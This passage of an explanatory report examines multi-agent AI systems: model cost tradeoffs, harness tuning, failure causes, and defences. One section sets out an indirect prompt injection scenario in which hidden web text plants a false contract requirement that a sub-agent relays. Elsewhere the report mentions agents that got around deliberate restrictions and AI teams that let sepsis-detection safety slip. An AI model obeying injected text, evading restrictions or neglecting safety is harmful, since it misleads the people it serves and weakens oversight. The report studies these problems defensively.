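Teo also compared a fixed sequence of agents with a design in which a supervisor checked each output and could send work back. The supervised design took longer and used more computation, but both resolved the same invoices. The test was too easy and too small to show much about supervisors in general. If the fixed sequence resolved 95% of the invoices, even the good checker from the earlier calculation, which catches 80% of errors, would fix fewer than two of the 44. Teo adds that the errors in his test invoices were clearly defined, and that a second attempt may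 help more with the ambiguous cases that people find hardest.

A smaller case study in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) had the opposite outcome. Agents matched nine invoices from three suppliers against a company's expense summary. Other agents checked the extracted data and caught three errors, including missing invoice numbers. A company needs these numbers to detect duplicates, and one agent needed four attempts to extract them. Without the checks, the next program would have run normally and produced a wrong result. This supports checking data before it is handed over, but not necessarily with a strong model, since a few lines of ordinary code can reject a record without an invoice number.

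Teo's work was a master's project for a client that MIT's *Rui Yang Teo* describes as a Fortune 100 healthcare company. He has no obvious interest in selling one tier of model over another. But he doesn't name the models, so other companies can't repeat the comparison or tell whether the cheaper ones were also older.

The client's figures suggest that choosing a model wasn't its main problem. One regional division processes 97% of its invoices without a person, while another processes only 67%. That difference is more than three times the gap between the best and worst setups. Teo attributes it to things like suppliers with several bank accounts, inconsistent tax treatment, and credit notes that existing systems can't handle.

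### Adapting the harness to a cheaper model

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that small models can do business work in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*. They tested three small open models, each with 8 to 30 billion total parameters, on seven business tasks. In one task, the agent had to process a company's equipment requests, tell each manager what the request would cost, and apply the reduction policy to any department that was over budget.

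In a general harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed this task correctly 97.3% of the time at $0.22 per query, and the small Gemma 4 26B completed it 75.0% of the time. After Yang and colleagues adapted the harness to the task, Gemma reached 98.3% at just under 2 cents per query, about 8% of Gemini's cost.

The adapted harness gave Gemma the same prewritten plan every time, removed the tools that the task didn't need, and blocked Gemma from sending the same message to the same person twice. In effect, the harness took over part of an orchestrator's job, since Gemma no longer had to work out how to split up the task.

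An automatic process found these changes. It runs the small model on sample tasks and scores the results. A second agent then reads the failed runs, works out what went wrong and edits the harness. The process tests the new version, adds it to a pool of earlier ones, and picks a promising version to improve next. It also keeps notes on past attempts so the second agent doesn't keep proposing the same fix.

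Results across all the tasks were more mixed than on the budget requests. Of 21 combinations of task and small model, 16 improved significantly, but only seven caught up with the frontier model. The best small model achieved 89.7% of the frontier model's performance at 4% of its cost. If the frontier model succeeds 90% of the time at 22 cents per task, the small model would succeed about 81% of the time and save 21 cents. By the break-even rule, the small model is then the better choice only if a failure costs less than about $2.30.

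Adaptation helped more when every instance of a task followed the same workflow, with accuracy 21.1% higher in the least varied setting than in the most varied one. It also improved the results of the more capable small models by 48.8%, compared with 15.5% for the less capable ones. Ali and colleagues also found that better models gained more from the new harness in Writer's software. A good harness therefore lowers the capability a task requires, but the model still needs a minimum level of capability.

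Most of the successful changes were simple. About 86% added instructions or background information, 43% created new tools, and 29% removed tools or made them easier to use. Any company with a written procedure could try the first kind of change by hand.

*Tuning the harness, not the model* (Hollon and Tangedipalli, 2026) reports a similar result from LangChain, which makes software for building agents. After LangChain tuned the harness, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 0.86 in its best run and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.87 in its best. A full run of the tests cost $4.48 with Nemotron and $43.48 with Opus. LangChain published this as a partner case study and benefits if readers believe that harnesses matter, so the result is weaker evidence than Yang and colleagues' Carnegie Mellon experiments.

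Some systems combine adapted instructions with a stronger model for hard cases. Nambiar (2026), in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, tried this on a banking benchmark. He found that different models can fail in different ways on the same prompt, so he wrote separate instructions for each model. One of his three budget settings also sent difficult situations to a larger model. He measured success on tasks he had not used to adapt the instructions, which makes it less likely that the instructions only work on familiar examples.

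The 7% in Nambiar's title doesn't include the developer's time, which can be the larger expense. If a frontier model costs 22 cents per task, cutting that to 7% saves about 20 cents. Four weeks of work by a developer who costs $4,000 a week would pay for itself after about 78,000 tasks. A bank may handle that many customer requests in a few days. A purchasing department that reviews 300 contracts a year would need about 260 years.

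Like the training of small orchestrators, Nambiar's method depends on knowing which runs succeeded, so it suits banking transactions better than contract reviews.

*Inference-Time Distillation* describes a method that needs less preparation. A strong model first does a small share of the tasks, and the system saves those runs as examples. A cheaper model then does the rest. At each step, the system gives it relevant examples and has it generate several possible actions. If the actions agree, the cheaper model continues, and if they differ, the strong model takes over. On a simulation of household tasks, this matched the strong model's accuracy and cut the cost per task from 5.9 cents to 2.4 cents. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, the cost fell to less than a third, but the system recovered only 79% of the strong model's accuracy. Agreement is a useful sign that a step is easy,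 but the system won't switch to the strong model if the cheaper one gives the same wrong answer every time.

### Small models trained for a single job

Training a small model on one narrow job can produce even larger savings. Airbnb uses language models to check whether content breaks its policy on transparent prices and payments. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha trained a model with 2 billion effective parameters for this task and compared it with larger models on 10,000 weighted examples. The small model matched the quality of frontier models at about 1% of the cost.

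The model also had to be fast, because Airbnb checks content thousands of times a minute before publishing it and needs each answer within 200 milliseconds. The trained model took less than 100 milliseconds. Without training, small models often missed distinctions that matter for Airbnb's policy, and Gibson and Elmalaha found that better prompts helped only to a limited extent. Airbnb runs the classifier for its own use, so it has a direct reason to get the comparison right.

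The investment firm Bridgewater wanted to automate the harder task of judging which financial documents contain something useful for an investment decision. In *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a custom model on expert-labelled examples, and it outperformed frontier models at a fraction of the cost. They worked with Thinking Machines, which sells the training tool they used. The result still fits with Airbnb's, because in both cases the small model learned something about the company's own standards that no general model could have learned.

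In a third example, Backbase, which sells software to banks, trained a 12-billion-parameter model to answer banking questions and to refuse when the available evidence didn't support an answer. *Backbase banking AI beats GPT-4.1 in live deployment* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that over seven months at a large US financial institution, the model's resolution rate was 7.1 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1's in a sample of 3,297 interactions. With a sample that large, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But Backbase ran the study itself, and GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so the result doesn't show that the small model would beat a current frontier model.

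All three models do the same job repeatedly, so they are better evidence for using cheap models as sub-agents than for using one as the orchestrator.

### Where stronger models still lead

Coding offers the clearest evidence that some tasks need a more capable model. Kilo, a company that sells a coding agent, compared its Auto Efficient setting, which routes work to cheaper models, with the average of several frontier models. According to Kilo's *Auto Efficient vs Frontier Models*, Auto Efficient completed 46.7% of the tasks at $19.60 per attempt, while the frontier models averaged 65.6% at $70.40 per attempt.

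Kilo advertises this as 71% of the frontier models' completion rate at 72% lower cost. The saving per completed task is about 61%. Kilo designed the benchmark and sells the cheaper setting, so it had no reason to exaggerate the 19-point gap in completion rates. Whether the saving justifies the extra failures depends largely on how many of them a company's own software tests would catch.

In *Small Models Have Arrived*, a personal account, software founder French-Owen (2026) makes the same distinction between kinds of work. He almost always uses the most expensive models for coding, but the fast-tier GPT-5.6 Luna impressed him at searching email and researching the web. Building a personalised page of the day's news cost him about 10 cents with Luna, compared with around a dollar with the previous generation of mid-tier models. Another founder told him that about 95% of running a company is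 routine follow-up, which is similar to the Wharton and Accenture figure but is one person's guess.

Some companies use cheaper models for coding. The financial company Revolut runs open GLM models on its own servers for roughly 2,000 engineers and keeps frontier models for exceptions, according to a talk by Revolut's David Abitbol summarised in AI Engineer's *Shipping like a startup, regulated like a bank* (2026). When Revolut first gave engineers Claude Code, some used large amounts of tokens without a clear return, so the company set limits. Engineers then saved their tokens for difficult coding and stopped using AI for the work around it.

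Abitbol reports that when Revolut moved to GLM 5.1, coding time improved by roughly 60% and the time to get a feature ready for release by 70%. Other changes may have contributed, so these figures can't show that GLM is as good as Claude. They do suggest that people hand over more of their work to a model when they don't have to ration its use, a benefit that benchmarks don't measure.

In financial research, the best models score about the same, and none is reliable. On a test of core analyst tasks, Vals AI's *Finance Agent* scores Claude Fable 5.2 at 69.47%, Gemini 4 Neon at 68.56% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.85%, as of 19 November 2026. Fable cost $4.83 per test, or about $6.95 per correct result. Opus costs half as much per token. If it used the same number of tokens, it would save $2.42 per test but fail 1.6 percentage points more often, so Fable would be worth its price only if a failure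 cost more than about $150. Even the best model gets almost a third of the answers wrong, so an analyst has to check the work whichever model the company picks.

On smaller office tasks, paying more often buys nothing measurable. Fronset's *When Paying More for a Model Stops Buying a Better Score* compares models on narrow types of work, with scores out of 10. For the three current Claude tiers, it includes these results:

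| Work | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a claim stays consistent | – | 8.69 | 8.60 |
| Setting up visual themes | 8.43 | – | 8.70 |
| Extracting the structure of a document | 8.35 | 7.60 | 7.85 |
| Labelling groups of documents by topic | 8.01 | 8.55 | 8.69 |

Opus cost twelve times as much as Sonnet for judging claims and about forty times as much as Haiku for visual themes. Fronset treats two models as tied when the margins of error around their scores overlap. It describes Haiku as clearly behind at labelling documents, but Haiku's range there reaches 8.37 and Sonnet's starts at 8.30, so the two may have tied on that task too under Fronset's rule.

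Fronset promotes its benchmark as a way to find the cheapest adequate model, so it has an interest in finding ties. Overlapping margins don't prove that two models are equally good, since a real difference can be too small for the test to detect. The results are most useful as a list of jobs where a company could try a cheap sub-agent first. None of these jobs involves planning work for other agents.

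### What it costs to replace a model

Companies also keep older models for a reason that has nothing to do with what their tasks require. Replacing a model in software that people already use takes work. In October 2026 VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports that 47% of them had replaced the model in a working system during the past year while keeping the rest of the application. Those respondents described the change as follows:

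| Effort or result | Share of those who replaced a model |
|---|---|
| Almost no extra effort | 13% |
| A few weeks or more of extra engineering | 70% |
| More than a month (part of the 70%) | 36% |
| New model did as well as the old one, or better | 55% |
| Performance fell, and they reworked the application or went back to the old model | 45% |

The survey had no questions about why companies changed models or whether the new one was cheaper. It also leaves out companies that wanted to switch but didn't because of the work involved, so switching may typically take more work than these answers suggest.

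Ben Kus, the technology chief at the document company Box, told VentureBeat that engineers build their software around one model, and a new one may behave differently. He said newer models often don't give better results, though executives often assume they will. Box now tests models and harnesses together. Sudhanshu Bist of Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, would let a small model finish a coding challenge that a larger one had started, but he would probably keep the existing model in a live system.

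The work of switching models can easily cancel out a price cut. Moving from Claude Fable 5 to the cheaper Fable 5.2 saves 4.4 cents on a task that used to cost 22 cents. If switching takes four weeks of a developer's time, as in the earlier example, the company has to run about 360,000 tasks to recover the cost. For a research task at the Finance Agent's price, the saving is about $1.20, and the company has to run about 13,000 tasks.

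Training a model further makes it harder to replace. During internal testing, PayPal moved its shopping agent to a smaller, faster model and trained that model further, which improved its accuracy but not enough. PayPal later decided to do less of this training, partly because it has to repeat the work for every new model. Yang and colleagues' adapted harnesses have the same drawback, since the instructions and tools that make one small model reliable may not suit the next. An automatic process like theirs could reduce the rework, provided the company has kept its sample tasks and a way to score them.

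Microsoft's *Optimizing the frontier* takes the opposite approach and advises companies to make every model replaceable, by building the harness and its stored information independently of any one family of models. Its reason is that a model could disappear because of a security incident, a policy dispute or a geopolitical shift. Microsoft sells access to many companies' models and gains when customers can switch between them. The risk is real, but a harness that suits every model equally gives up some of the adaptation that lets a small model do a frontier model's job. A company can protect itself by keeping the harness's general parts separate from the instructions written for one model, so that only those instructions have to change when the model does.

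Delaying a switch to a newer model can also be expensive. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* estimates from measured costs per task that a given level of capability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier. If a task's requirements stay the same, a company that still uses last year's top model for it may be paying many times the price of a new fast-tier model that does it equally well. Keeping an old orchestrator therefore makes most sense when it handles few tasks, because switching would save little compared with the cost of weeks of engineering. With millions of tasks a year, the savings can quickly cover the cost of even a difficult switch.

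## How delegation chains fail in practice

Whether a stronger orchestrator is worth its price also depends on why delegated work fails. A better model can't repair a harness that loses messages, and it may not detect a job that nobody assigned. Researchers look for the causes in the records of failed runs, which contain the briefs, tool calls and reports.

### What failed runs have in common

The best-known study of this kind dates from March 2025. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected runs from seven frameworks for teams of agents, with the help of six expert annotators. They started without a fixed list of failures and built one from what they read, ending with 14 kinds in three groups. A language model then used the list to label 1,642 runs:

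| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), ignoring the task's instructions (11.8%) |
| Agents out of step with each other | 32% | Drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking about something unclear (6.8%) |
| Checking and finishing | 24% | Approving a wrong result (9.1%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

An earlier version of the study, with just over 200 runs, had similar shares of 42%, 37% and 21%, as cited in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

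A better model could still prevent some of the 44% of failures, because weak models also repeat steps and fail to follow instructions. The list leaves out plain mistakes such as wrong arithmetic, so *MAADBench* (2026) adds a category for an agent's own reasoning errors and another for errors that come from an earlier step.

The models in the 2025 study are now old, and some of its researchers have since moved away from a single list of failure types. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, had software build a separate list from each system's runs. On average, the lists for two kinds of work shared only 14% of their entries. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) found that 63% of the failures it collected from GitHub belonged to types with no counterpart in the 2025 list.

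The mix of causes also varies between systems. In *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026), bad task splitting caused 34% of failures in one system that writes code and none in two others. The percentages imply only 19 to 39 failures per system, but a company would still learn more from reading thirty of its own failed runs than from any published percentages.

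### Four ways a hand-over goes wrong

Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues recorded more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the best source of traces from newer models. Each agent had private files and acted for its own person or organisation, unlike a company's own sub-agents. But in the legal and customer-record tasks, one lead agent coordinated specialists that shared its goal, much like an orchestrator.

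The first cause of failure is a vague brief. In one legal task, the lead asked a specialist for help and described a confidential memo from Brussels as background, without checking which documents the specialist could open. The specialist replied that it had only an internal investigation report and that its whole answer came from that report. Other specialists in the study filled such gaps with assumptions from the brief and didn't say so.

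A stronger orchestrator would write a clearer brief, and a stronger sub-agent is more likely to report what it is missing. Software can help both by listing each sub-agent's files in the orchestrator's instructions. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that leads mostly contacted a specialist when the task named the documents that specialist held. When the task didn't name the document, one lead wrote that a loan commitment letter was unavailable, although a specialist it never contacted had it. Outdated briefs, like the one in the payroll example, are harder to catch because nothing in them looks unclear.

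Second, a summary can drop a condition. A coordinator handling a discount request asked a legal specialist whether an approval existed. The specialist returned the full record, which allowed the discount mainly on condition that price protection lasted at most 12 months and renewal increases were capped at 7%. The coordinator never passed the record to the agent that updated the customer database, so the final entry lacked the conditions.

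The legal specialist's answer was complete, so a stronger model in that role wouldn't have helped. A stronger orchestrator might have, but fixing this in software is safer. If conditions have their own field in the approval record, the harness can copy them to every later step and reject a database entry that leaves them out.

Third, an orchestrator may accept an unverified result as fact. One team had to find out who won the 2026 football World Cup, and only one agent had web access. That agent's built-in web tool refused two requests, so the agent reported that it couldn't look anything up, and the team failed. In another run, an agent with the same access used the command line instead and found that Spain had won.

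A harness that tests every tool before work starts would have shown the orchestrator that the report was wrong. A more persistent sub-agent would also have solved the problem, but persistence has a drawback. Shekkizhar and colleagues also list cases where agents got around deliberate restrictions.

Using a stronger orchestrator is a poor solution to this third problem. In all the runs, the researchers found no agent reopening a source to check another agent's factual claim, even though several of the models were among the best available. Agents sometimes redid calculations, and factual checks happened when software enforced them. Skipped or botched checks matter because *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found that verification failures strongly predict the failure of the whole task.

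Finally, a task can end too early or never end. A lead agent writing a memo on market shares contacted two of its three specialists, waited four times and filed the memo. The specialist with the key expert report was still waiting for a colleague, and by the time the specialist had finished, the lead no longer accepted messages. The memo still scored 95% because the scoring covered only its contents. In other runs, agents kept asking each other questions and never submitted anything.

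Better software is the main fix for both early filing and repeated requests. The harness tracks which requests are still open and can block the final answer until each one has a reply or has timed out. It can also stop an agent that keeps sending the same request. In the study, early filing became more common as teams grew, which suggests that a stronger model would have the same problem with a larger team.

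Shekkizhar and colleagues propose a fix for each of their 20 kinds of failure, but only about a quarter of the fixes change the model alone. They didn't test these fixes. They found that changing the lead agent altered the score, while changing the specialists produced about as many gains as losses. This supports the view that the central role matters most, but their scoring exaggerates the lead's importance because a lead can raise its score by writing a longer document from its own files.

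### Finding the agent that caused a failure

To repair a chain, a developer has to know where it failed. Researchers usually look for the decisive error, the earliest step at which a correct action would have made the run succeed. The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs in which experts marked that step and the agent responsible.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave current models part of this benchmark. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, used the whole benchmark with the much older GPT-4o. The short runs average 9 steps and the long ones 29 in Zheng and colleagues' description:

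| Model and method | Short runs: right agent | Short runs: right step | Long runs: right agent | Long runs: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 59.5% | 15.9% | 48.3% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o with Liao and colleagues' method | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, asked directly | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
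| GPT-5.6 Sol, asked directly | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The mid-tier Terra did at least as well as the larger Sol on every measure. Judging from Zheng and colleagues' percentages, there were only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so the difference on long runs is three cases. Still, these results give no sign that the most expensive model is the best at finding faults.

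A good procedure improved the old model's performance about as much as two years of progress did. Liao and colleagues' method starts at the wrong answer and works backwards through the results that each step used. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. It then selects up to four suspect steps and has the model judge whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. The method doesn't rerun any part of the task, so these judgements are untested.

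A model can be badly wrong about how a team would perform without some of its agents. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared models' predictions with real tests in which they removed agents from a team and ran the task again. On planning tasks in Minecraft, the predictions disagreed with the real results in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly by predicting success where the team failed. GPT-5.4 was no better at this than GPT-5 mini.

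In the same study, removing agents showed that the orchestrator was the bottleneck, as expected, since no other agent assigns work. Lu and colleagues then kept every role but replaced GPT-5.4 with the weaker GPT-OSS-120B, one agent at a time. On a scale where 1 means that every agent matters equally, orchestrated teams scored 0.58 for removal and 0.93 for replacement. A team can't work without an orchestrator, but in this test the orchestrator's model didn't matter much more than any other agent's. The scale measures how evenly the effect is spread across agents, not how large it is, and these figures come from one game.

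A wrong diagnosis usually wastes a few test runs during repairs, but it matters more when deciding liability. If a supplier's agent provided the payroll rules and a consultant's agent checked the contract, the company may have to show whose mistake caused a fine. The best direct answers in the table named the wrong agent in 18% of long runs and the wrong step in 64%, which is far too often to settle a dispute.

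People don't always agree on what caused a failure either. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators who knew such systems well first judged failed runs separately. Their agreement was 0.72 on the agent responsible and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and they had to discuss the uncertain cases to reach a common verdict. A contract between a company and its suppliers should therefore specify who keeps the original briefs, reports and tool results, because a summary won't be enough to identify the cause later.

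Creating failures with a known cause is one way to avoid the disagreement. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, whose creators inserted an error into successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. A company can do the same on a small scale, for instance by replacing a current rule in the searcher's report with a repealed one and checking whether the orchestrator detects the error.

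### Why a team can be less careful than one agent

Sometimes no single step is clearly at fault, because every agent did its own job and nobody checked the combined result. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues studied this in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), using two programming tasks and ten consulting proposals. In the first task, agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program had to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient.

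The agents could not meet both goals. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, so even a program that treated only 27 of 100 patients, all correctly, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up. The second task had a similar conflict between keeping misinformation out of a news feed and attracting views.

One agent did each task alone, and a team of nine copies of the same model also did it. In the team, a project manager split the work into eight parts and gave each to a coder. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation. The teams scored lower by these amounts:

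| Model | Sepsis, in percentage points | News feed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

The most capable model had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. On the consulting proposals, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 and smaller for most of the others. Testing a model alone therefore does not reliably predict how its team will behave, and using a stronger model in every role does not solve the problem.

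Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Coders in a team rarely ran the finished program on real patient data, and those that noticed it missed patients were less likely to fix it. The average gap on sepsis across the five models was 24 points, but it fell to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. On the news feed, these behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, so the cause there is less clear.

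They then tried many ways to close the gap. The table gives the average improvement over the basic team for the most informative ones, with the single agent for comparison:

| Change to the team | Sepsis, in percentage points | News feed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| One coder responsible for the safety of the whole program | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Written safety requirements from the project manager | +15.2 | +5.3 |
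| Both the responsible coder and the written requirements | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

Reviews by a separate agent, another coder or the project manager did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Making every coder responsible for safety also failed, as did an instruction to report concerns to the project manager. Unlike the reviewers, the responsible coder had permission to change anyone's code.

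The written requirements worked by making agents more cautious in their own parts of the work, not by increasing testing. That caution has a downside, since a program that treats everyone would get a perfect safety score but ignore the budget. All the agents were Claude models, and the study didn't vary the orchestrator separately, so it can't show how a weak orchestrator with strong coders would behave.

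In the payroll example, three sub-agents could each write an accurate report without any of them considering whether the company is allowed to sign the contract. The orchestrator should give that question to one named agent or keep it for itself, and whichever agent takes it needs the authority to reopen the others' work.

### Results that change from run to run

A single successful trial is weak evidence of how a system will perform when it does the same job every week. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes between consistency in an agent's results, in the steps it takes, and in the time and money it uses. Steps that vary between runs make audits harder because each run may fail in a new way, and costs that vary make it hard to set a budget.

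An average success rate doesn't show whether a system fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones. Suppose a system completes 80% of contract reviews. If it always fails on the same 20%, the company can learn which contracts to give to a person. If every contract has an 80% chance of success each time, only about 51% will pass three times in a row, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. A company should therefore run each test task several times before it chooses an orchestrator.

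It also helps to look at both the worst runs and the successful ones. In the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, combining a responsible agent with written requirements raised the worst tenth of the sepsis results as well as the average. *MASIF* (2026) finds that successful and failed runs both contain errors that didn't decide the outcome. An orchestrator may ignore a sub-agent's mistake by luck in one run and rely on it in another.

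### Hostile text and permissions

The errors described so far are accidents, but a web page can also contain text that someone wrote to manipulate an AI agent, perhaps hidden from human readers. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It works because a model processes instructions and information as one stream of text and can treat the information as instructions.

Suppose the payroll searcher opens such a page. According to the hidden text, a contract is valid only after an outside "verification service" has received a copy. The searcher can't open the contract, so it does no direct harm. But it may include the false requirement in its report, in its own words and next to a link. The orchestrator, which does have the contract, then sees a recommendation from its own sub-agent, without the signs that might have made the original text look suspicious.

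*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) treats this as a version of the confused deputy, an old problem in computer security in which someone tricks a program acting on their behalf into misusing permissions they don't have themselves. Tallam proposes limiting what any agent can do, however convincing the text it has read.

Permissions should narrow at every hand-over. An agent may do only what everyone above it in the chain may do as well:

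| Who | Permissions |
|---|---|
| The purchasing manager | Read contracts, search the web, send email |
| The orchestrator | Read contracts, search the web |
| The searcher's own settings | Search the web, send email |
| What the searcher can actually do | Search the web |

The searcher can't send email because the orchestrator can't, even though a developer once allowed the searcher to. Permissions should also expire when the task ends. The harness has to enforce both limits, because Xiong and colleagues found that even strong orchestrators give sub-agents too much access.

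Narrowing permissions protects the company from a deceived sub-agent but not from a deceived orchestrator, which has broader permissions and reads every report. Tallam therefore adds rules that depend on what has already happened. For example, an agent that has read a confidential file may lose the right to send anything outside the company for the rest of the session. The system can also pause an action, ask a person, reduce the agent's permissions or undo a change.

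Another defence that Tallam describes, CaMeL, bases the plan only on the user's request, so text from the web can't change it. This is safer, but it gives up some of the benefit of a strong orchestrator. In Koh and colleagues' experiment, that benefit came mostly from revising the plan after reading reports. CaMeL therefore suits routine jobs with a fixed order of steps better than open-ended research.

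Tallam tested the core of his design on its own, and it enforced the narrowing of permissions in every trial. He hasn't yet tested a full system with live agents under attack. Limits on permissions are useful because they don't depend on whether a more capable orchestrator would be harder to deceive.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Independent checks have the best support, provided they cover the whole result. When Cemri and colleagues added a final check against the user's overall goal to ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, its success rate rose by 15.6%. Clearer roles raised it by 9.4%, with the same model in both cases. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues more generally that checks on each part can't replace a check on the whole, because parts that work on their own can still fail when combined.

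A cheaper check is to have an agent review its own work at set points against a list of common failures. In the 2026 work by Cemri and colleagues, a coding agent solved 60% of 50 software repair tasks when it wrote free-form criticism of its own attempts, 68% when it used the list published in 2025, and 70% when it used a list built from its own runs. The agent's own list therefore led to only one more repair than the published one. A company could start with the published list and write its own later.

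Fixed report formats are plausible but less well tested. Shekkizhar and colleagues recommend separate fields for sources, permissions and what an agent may disclose. For the payroll searcher, fields for the effective date and the official source would make a missing date obvious. But weak models can struggle to follow formats. *MASLab* (2025) found that format errors caused more than half of one agent team's failures on two tests when the team ran on a 14-billion-parameter model. That model is old, but anyone using a very small orchestrator should count format errors separately and have the harness send faulty reports back for correction.

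Depth limits restrict how many levels of sub-agents can start sub-agents of their own. The case for them is mainly arithmetic, since each level adds another summary and another step that can fail. Limits on rounds and spending guard against runaway loops and endless retries, both of which appear in a catalogue of 63 incidents in live systems that *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions. These limits stop a run without finishing its task, and in the code-writing system where bad task splitting was common, 17% of the failures were runs that reached the limit on rounds. The harness should make the orchestrator report what it didn't finish, so that nobody mistakes a cut-off run for a complete one.

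Escalation to a person fails if it depends on an agent noticing the problem. That is probably why the instruction to report safety concerns did so little in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment, where at least one agent in the basic team noticed harm in only 27% of sepsis runs and 7% of news-feed runs. Fixed triggers are safer, such as having the harness call a person whenever two reports conflict, a rule has no effective date, or an agent wants to send a file outside the company. That person should see the original source as well as the orchestrator's summary.

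How sensitive the triggers for human review should be depends on the cost of a review and the cost of a mistake. If a review takes $5 of an employee's time and a wrong answer costs $50, the review is worthwhile when it has more than a 10% chance of preventing a wrong answer. For contracts where a mistake could cost $5,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%, so a person should read every contract.
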